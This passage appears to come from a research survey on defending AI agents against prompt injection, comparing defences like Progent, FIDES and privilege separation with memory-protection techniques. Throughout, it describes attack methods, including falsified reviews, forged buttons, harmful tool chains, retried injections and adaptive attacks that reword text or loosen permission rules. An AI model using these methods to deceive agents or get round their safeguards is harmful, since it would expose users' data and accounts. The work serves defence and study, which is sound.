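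*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proposes a way to make the distinction precise for leaks of private data. It compares an agent with an imaginary reference agent that has the same plan and safeguards but never obeys untrusted content. A leak counts against the real agent only if the reference agent would not have leaked the same data. For example, a user might tell an assistant to send their calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. A stranger who gets the calendar by injecting an instruction could have got it by requesting a meeting, so the injection reveals nothing extra. If the injection makes the assistant also send a password reset code, that leak does count, because no meeting request would have produced the code.

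Applied more broadly, the comparison suggests that an attack is not a failure of separation if its false information would also have misled a model that ignored every instruction in its data. Dongol's proofs don't establish this broader claim, because they exclude attacks that make an agent act without leaking anything, such as the unwanted purchase, and agents whose model chooses each tool call as it goes.

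OpenAI has reached a similar view of what training can achieve. Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble scams aimed at people. Recognising such an attack is then as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary information. OpenAI concludes that designers should also limit the damage a deceived agent can do, just as a company caps the refunds its customer-service staff can give.

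For the forecast, data injection is better evidence than the tool chains were. It works without an injected instruction, outsiders can carry it out by posting a comment or a review, and it succeeded about half the time against a model that resisted nearly all standard injections. It also suggests that attacks on agents may not develop in the same order as attacks on memory. Memory attackers spent years reusing code before better protection of control flow gave them a reason to target data. Against an agent, falsifying data may be the easier attack from the start, because an attacker who can post a review doesn't need to find a memory flaw first.

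## Which lessons of memory protection carry over to AI agents

A buffer overflow depends on a programmer's mistake, and checking the length of the input fixes it. An agent that handles email has no equivalent mistake to correct, because it has to read strangers' text and anything it reads can influence its next action. Developers therefore have to assume that hostile text will reach the model and design their defences accordingly.

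Non-executable memory is also more consistent than learned separation. The processor applies one fixed rule, so repeated attempts to run code from a page marked non-executable all fail. A trained model resists each injection only with some probability. Learned separation is therefore more like address randomisation (ASLR), which a lucky guess can defeat. Pant and colleagues pair guardrail classifiers and text filters with stack canaries and randomised addresses in their table of matching parts, and the model's own training arguably belongs in the same row.

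### Retries and secrets

If every attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each malicious email has a 3% chance of succeeding, roughly the rate at which OpenAI's attacker GPT-Red succeeded with indirect attacks on GPT-6 Sol, a single email will probably fail, but the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or about 78%. Against GPT-6 Astra, where about 0.21% of attempts succeeded, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds would be 10%, and an attacker would need more than 700 emails to reach 78%.

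Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's success. Yin and colleagues' attacker succeeded in 21.4% of single attempts on GPT-6 Luna. The formula predicts at least one success within ten attempts in 91% of cases, but the measured figure was 47.3%, presumably because attempts succeeded easily in some cases and almost always failed in others. An attacker who learns from failures can succeed more often than the formula predicts. When Kurakin and colleagues let their team of agents continue from 150 queries to 320, its success rate against Gemini 4 Argon rose from 13% of scenarios to 34%. Independent attempts would have raised it to about 26%, although with only 100 scenarios, part of the difference could be chance.

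ASLR has two advantages that a trained model lacks. First, a wrong guess usually crashes the program, which someone may notice, whereas an agent that resists an injection carries on to the next email. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends logging failed tool calls because they may reveal an attacker who is still refining an attack. Logging them would restore some of this advantage. Second, each machine chooses its own random addresses, but all copies of a model have the same weights, so an attacker can develop an attack on one copy and use it on another.

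Developers can also randomise parts of an agent's input. Choi and colleagues replaced the predictable numbers of buttons on a web page with random strings of six characters. Attacks using forged buttons then always failed against all six models unless the attacker knew the right string, in which case they succeeded 60% to 100% of the time. Against Claude Opus 4.5, an attacker with the right string succeeded more often than without randomisation (73.3% versus 33.3%), perhaps because the matching string made the button look genuine. As with ASLR, the protection fails once the attacker learns the secret. Randomisation also works only for data with named or numbered parts, so it can't protect ordinary prose.

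Unlike a processor, a model can consider what an action is for. Claude Opus 5 refused about 70% of the malicious tasks that Edelman and colleagues gave it, whether the request came from the user or an attacker. This judgement can prevent harm even after the boundary between instructions and data has failed, but it works best when the harm is visible in a single step. Kurakin and colleagues cite an agent that lists the files in a folder, encrypts them and deletes the originals. These steps are routine administration if each happens in a separate session, but together they amount to a ransomware attack.

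### The confusable deputy

David C thinks that comparing prompt injection with older attacks can be dangerous. SQL injection has a complete remedy, and developers who expect one for prompt injection may trust a product that claims to provide it. The objection also applies to comparisons with memory attacks, because David C counts buffer overflows among the attacks in which the machine processes data and instructions differently, which lets a defence enforce the difference.

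David C prefers to regard a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but on this view a language model will always be open to confusion. Designers should therefore limit the damage a confused model can do, and consider not using a model if they can't accept the remaining risk.

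This argument rules out a counterpart of non-executable memory inside the model, but much of the rest of memory protection still applies. David C recommends constraining what the system does with ordinary software, giving it few privileges, and monitoring it. Memory defenders reached similar conclusions once they accepted that programs would still have flaws. He also warns that developers are now adding language models to most kinds of software the way they once built databases into websites, without protecting them. SQL injection attacks on those websites peaked around 2010, and it took a decade of breaches to establish safer defaults.

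### Enforcement outside the model

Shadow stacks, which keep a second copy of each return address, became much safer once the processor rather than the program protected that copy. A warning in an agent's system prompt resembles the older version, which software protected, because the model processes the warning and the attacker's text in the same computation.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the two approaches directly. An automated attacker tried for hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from a model under nine combinations of defences. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. The only defence that held was ordinary code that checked each response before the user received it, and it let no secret through in 15,000 attacks. The task suited this defence, though, since a program can search for a secret it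 already knows more easily than it can recognise a harmful payment.

For agents, CERT.at recommends hard-coded controls with finely divided permissions. An agent might be free to propose a calendar entry after reading an email, for example, but not to delete an appointment. Progent, which Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe, works in this way but adjusts the permissions to each task:

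1. A language model reads the user's request, before the agent has seen any outside content, and writes rules for which tools the agent may use and with what arguments.
2. Ordinary software compares every tool call with the rules and blocks any call that they don't allow.
3. As the agent learns more, the rule-writing model may propose new rules.
4. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, determines whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones did not. If they would, the change needs approval.

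If A(P) is the set of calls that the current rules allow, and A(P′) the set that the proposed rules allow, Progent accepts a change automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the rules allow only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent emails to the user's own account on the chat service Slack, so the rule-writing model proposes letting the agent read email and post to Slack. This adds permissions and needs approval. Once the agent has looked up the user's account name, the model restricts the Slack tool to that account, which needs no approval. If an injection in one of the recent emails then causes the agent to try to forward the inbox to a stranger, the call fails because no rule allows the agent to send email. The injection might fool the rule-writing model too, but its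 proposal would add a permission and therefore need approval.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o as both the agent and the rule-writer, and assumed a careless user who approved every request. Even so, only 1.0% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded, compared with 39.9% without Progent. On a second benchmark, with ten kinds of agent, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The initial rules alone cut the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%, and a careful human reviewer brought it to zero. Only 6% of rule changes needed approval.

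Most of the remaining successes on the second benchmark involved a malicious tool whose name and description closely resembled those of a tool the task needed. These attacks succeeded because the rules were wrong, even though the software enforced them exactly. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues more generally that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that hostile text in a tool result could lead the update process to relax them. The solver addresses this relaxation only if the approver refuses the bad changes.

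Progent makes agents only slightly less useful. Shi and colleagues report almost no loss of usefulness, and Choi and colleagues found that it lowered the completion rate by about five percentage points in their test.

### Layers that fail for different reasons

Non-executable memory and ASLR work well together because code reuse, the usual way round the first, requires addresses that the second hides. In general, the chance that an attack gets past two layers is

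P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed)

Suppose a model follows 3% of injections and a filter misses 10% of them. If the two failures are independent, 0.3% of attacks get past both. If the filter misses every attack that succeeds against the model, the figure is 3%, the same as with no filter.

*Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (Alam, Islam and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter that could easily have this problem. The filter sits between an application and the model, and ranks the parts of each request from highest to lowest as system, developer, user and retrieved documents. It first looks for suspicious phrases in the lower-ranked parts, then removes text that imitates a role label, then blocks the request if a lower-ranked part matches a list of forbidden directives. It intercepted all 100 sample attacks and none of the 50 harmless requests, and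 typically added 0.04 milliseconds. With so few harmless requests, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 6%.

Alam and colleagues named their defense after control-flow integrity, but it works much more like a text filter. Control-flow integrity checks a program's jumps as the program makes them, regardless of the input that led there. Alam and colleagues' filter checks the wording of the input and does not check what the model does with it. Their comparison figure of 100% for an unprotected system counts attacks that would have reached the model, whether or not the model would have obeyed them. They acknowledge that paraphrased or disguised attacks may get through and that the filter does not yet cover chains of tool calls. David C warns against lists of forbidden phrases because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

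As a second layer, such a list adds least against the attacks that still fool a trained model. Training already makes models resist familiar override phrases, so those attacks are likely to use unfamiliar wording, which the list will probably miss too. Using a second copy of the same model as a checker has a similar weakness. Guo and colleagues added such a checker to their trained model, and it prevented only about two-fifths of the paid attackers' successes, far fewer than an unrelated check of similar strength should have.

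Progent fails for different reasons, because it ignores the wording of the attack and checks the resulting tool call. Shi and colleagues combined it with two models that were already fairly resistant to injection:

| Model | Attacks succeeded without Progent | With Progent | Share of successes removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.8% | 0.5% | 93% |
| Meta SecAlign | 4.8% | 0.3% | 94% |

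If the layers failed independently, the last column would be the same for every model. It is slightly lower for the resistant models, but the underlying numbers are small, so the difference could be chance. Learned separation and a check on tool calls evidently complement each other. This is a good reason to keep training models, even if training can never give a guarantee.

### Limits on what a deceived agent can reach

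David C recommends something like a browser's sandbox for agents, in which a model's privileges drop to those of the person whose text it is processing. An agent reading a stranger's email, for example, should be able to do only what the stranger could do. The idea comes from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into an exact rule in Microsoft's FIDES system. Every piece of data has two labels, one listing who may read it and the other recording whether its source is trusted. Anything the agent derives from several pieces keeps the restrictions of all of them. If Ann, Bob and Carla may read one document, and Bob, Carla and Dev may read another, only Bob and Carla may read a summary of both. If either document is untrusted, so is the summary.

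Ordinary software can enforce two rules before each tool call. The agent may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if nothing untrusted influenced the decision. It may send data only to people on that data's list of readers. The first rule stops an injection from triggering the action. The second limits the damage if the agent obeys an injection, because the data can't go to anyone outside that list.

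These rules would make an ordinary agent nearly useless. The first email it read would make its whole context untrusted, and it could take no consequential action for the rest of the task. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted text in a variable and showing the main model only the variable's name. If a user asks the agent to send a colleague a summary of three emails, the main model fetches the emails without seeing their contents. It asks a second model, which has no tools, to summarise them, and then sends the variable that contains the summary. A malicious email could make the summary wrong or empty but could not change the recipient.

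Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, again with GPT-4o. After correcting for cases the benchmark misjudged, they counted 152 successful attacks against an unprotected agent and none against FIDES. The software that enforced the rules was essential to this result, since 21 attacks succeeded with the rules switched off because the model could still open a variable and obey what it found there.

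The cost was high. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks that each agent completed, with no attack:

| Setting | No protection | Rules without variables | FIDES | Tasks whose next step depends on what the agent reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

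Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES's average task completion rate was 8 percentage points higher than that of an agent that followed the same rules without variables. But FIDES completed 50% of tasks on average, while the unprotected agent completed 84%.

Some of this loss comes from the model and some from the rules. In the travel setting, GPT-4o often handled variables badly, and OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, raised the completion rate from 41% to 68%. Better models should further reduce the loss that comes from the model. In banking, many tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules forbid when the file is untrusted. Even with a perfect model, FIDES could be expected to complete only about 56% of the banking tasks, and GPT-4o already came close to that.

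FIDES's guarantee covers only data that tools pass on directly. Someone who can see which tools the agent calls may still infer something about what it has read. Preventing this would require blocking almost every outward call after the agent had seen anything confidential, which Costa and colleagues judged too restrictive.

### Numbers instead of text

Memory-safe languages remove flaws that other defences only make harder to exploit. Pant and colleagues leave the entry for a language-model equivalent open in their table. No known method removes a model's confusion between instructions and data, but a designer can sometimes keep untrusted text away from the model that makes the decisions and still give that model the information it needs.

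FIDES includes a partial version of this. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, too little to contain an instruction, so a rule could let an agent act on one even if it came from an untrusted email. Costa and colleagues described the idea but left it out of their AgentDojo test. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025), Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues built three agents around it. In each, a quarantined model reads the untrusted text but can't choose actions. It can pass only numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a fixed list to a privileged model, which acts on them. Software enforces the format.

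Their shopping agent relies on customer reviews, any of which could contain an injection. The quarantined model gives each review one score from 0 to 10 for how strongly it supports the product and another for how relevant it is. The privileged model receives the median scores and the number of reviews. In a similar calendar agent, the quarantined model converts the other person's emails into a list of standard time slots.

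Fixing software bugs is harder because a bug report contains details that are hard to express as numbers. The quarantined model reads the report and passes on the type of bug, the expected size of the fix, and the file and line numbers of the suspicious code. Another model, which has not seen the report, examines the code and writes three possible plans. A quarantined judge that has seen the report chooses a plan by its number, and the privileged model carries it out.

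| Agent | Tasks completed, unprotected | Tasks completed, protected | Attacks succeeded, unprotected | Attacks succeeded, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping (GPT-4o) | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar (GPT-4o) | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing (GPT-5.2) | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The shopping and calendar agents lost no performance, because they needed only a few numbers to make their decisions. The bug-fixing agent's completion rate fell by about a third. Jacob and colleagues had to test many formats before settling on one for bug reports, and every new kind of agent would need its own design. The method also requires at least two models for each agent, which makes it more expensive to run.

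The history of memory protection suggests that losses of usefulness like these will largely determine which defences people use. Szekeres and colleagues found that defences which slowed programs by more than about 10% rarely spread, however well they worked. A failed task is usually worse than a slow one, so FIDES and the protected bug-fixing agent would probably have difficulty becoming standard for general-purpose assistants. Rust spread in Android partly because it saved developers work. The calendar agent comes closest to offering a similar advantage, since it gives a strong guarantee and loses almost no usefulness, but it does only a narrow job its designers understood in advance.

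### Tool chains and falsified data

The four defences were mainly intended to stop injected instructions. Their designs, together with Choi and colleagues' measurements, give some idea of how they would handle attacks that contain none:

| Defence | Harmful tool chain | Falsified data |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt control-flow integrity | Misses it | Misses it |
| Progent | Blocks it if the task does not need every call | Blocks some; 22.2% of attacks succeeded |
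| FIDES | Blocks leaks if the labels are correct | Blocks forged records; blocks false claims only by rejecting true ones too |
| Type-directed privilege separation | Blocks chains that depend on passing on an attacker's text | Blocks forged records, but not false values |

Shah and Kathrotia's auditor and notifier can together send passwords to an outside address. If the developer's task needs both tools, Progent will allow both. Because it checks each call separately and does not track the password between tools, it would stop the leak only if a rule also restricted the destination. FIDES would stop the leak, as CompGuard did, because the report would inherit the password's list of readers, which would not include the outside address. Type-directed privilege separation can prevent a stranger's text from starting the chain of calls, but it would not stop a chain ordered by the developer.

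A chain of actions that leaks no data is harder to catch. Listing, encrypting and deleting files sends no data to anyone, so the rule about readers does not apply. If the user appears to have asked for each step, the rule about trusted decisions allows them all. Costa and colleagues note that FIDES could be extended to check the whole sequence of actions, but someone would first have to specify which sequences are dangerous. Reviewers of agent skills face the same difficulty.

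The defences divide differently against falsified data. FIDES would store the product review containing the forged shop button in a variable, and Jacob and colleagues' shopping agent would reduce the review to two scores, so the forgery would not reach the main model in either case. Progent would receive only a request to click a certain button, and would block it only if its rules singled out the purchase button.

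These protections depend on correct labels. CaMeL, which has a similar design to FIDES, apparently lost correct labels through a programming error. Choi and colleagues also concluded that labels detailed enough to stop such attacks often make an agent less useful, especially with large, untidy sources such as web pages.

A plausible lie is a different problem, because correct labels can't show whether a claim is true. In the refund example, FIDES would block a payment based on an untrusted email, whether or not the head of department had really approved it. If its rules accepted a yes-or-no answer about whether the email mentioned an approval, the agent would pay even if the approval was fake. These are the two extremes of the trade-off that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian proved.

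Jacob and colleagues exclude misinformation from the attacks they try to prevent, and acknowledge that a deceptive text could lead the quarantined model to pass on misleading values. Their shopping agent is less exposed than most because it takes the median of the review scores. One glowing fake review among 20 honest ones hardly changes the median, so an attacker would need to write a large share of the reviews. An agent working from a single bug report has no such protection, and a false report could direct it to any file in the project.

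### What adaptive attackers might still find

Adaptive attacks have repeatedly succeeded against defences that looked strong in fixed tests. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) measured the difference for several defences on a small Qwen model. The strongest fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the strongest adaptive attack 41.8%. Some defences that had done best in the fixed tests let through up to half of the adaptive attacks.

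A failed adaptive attack is not much reassurance either. *RAISED* (2026) presents a training method for agents, and the results it offers as evidence come only from tests against fixed attacks. It also tried an automated attacker that learns from its successes, but against most of the defended models the attacker had no successes to learn from. *RAISED* rightly does not treat this as evidence that the models were robust.

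Progent is the only one of the four defences whose designers tested it against adaptive attacks. Shi and colleagues tried two kinds of injected text that urged the rule-writing model to grant more permissions, and an automated method that searched for successful injections. They again assumed a user who approved everything, and the attack success rate rose only marginally. These attacks aimed to loosen the rules. An attacker could instead do harm through calls the rules already allow, which Shi and colleagues place outside Progent's scope. Their example is a seller who tricks an agent into preferring one legitimate product over another.

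Costa and colleagues used one of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, Jacob and colleagues used one fixed injection for each agent, and Alam and colleagues used a fixed set of samples. Testing only fixed attacks is a serious omission for Alam and colleagues' filter, because its protection depends entirely on the attacker's wording. It matters less for the other two defenses, whose central guarantees don't depend on wording. For example, if the software works as designed, an attacker can't get a sentence through a channel that accepts only numbers, however the sentence is worded.

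An adaptive attacker would instead look for harm that the permitted values can still cause. Carlini and colleagues tested control-flow integrity in a similar way: they assumed a perfect version of it, let the attacker write anything to memory, and examined what damage remained possible. An equivalent test of Jacob and colleagues' bug-fixing agent would assume that the attacker fully controls the quarantined models. The attacker could then choose which files the agent examines and which of three plans it follows, but could not write the plan. This would give the attacker far less power than an injected instruction does, but nobody has yet measured how much harm it would allow.
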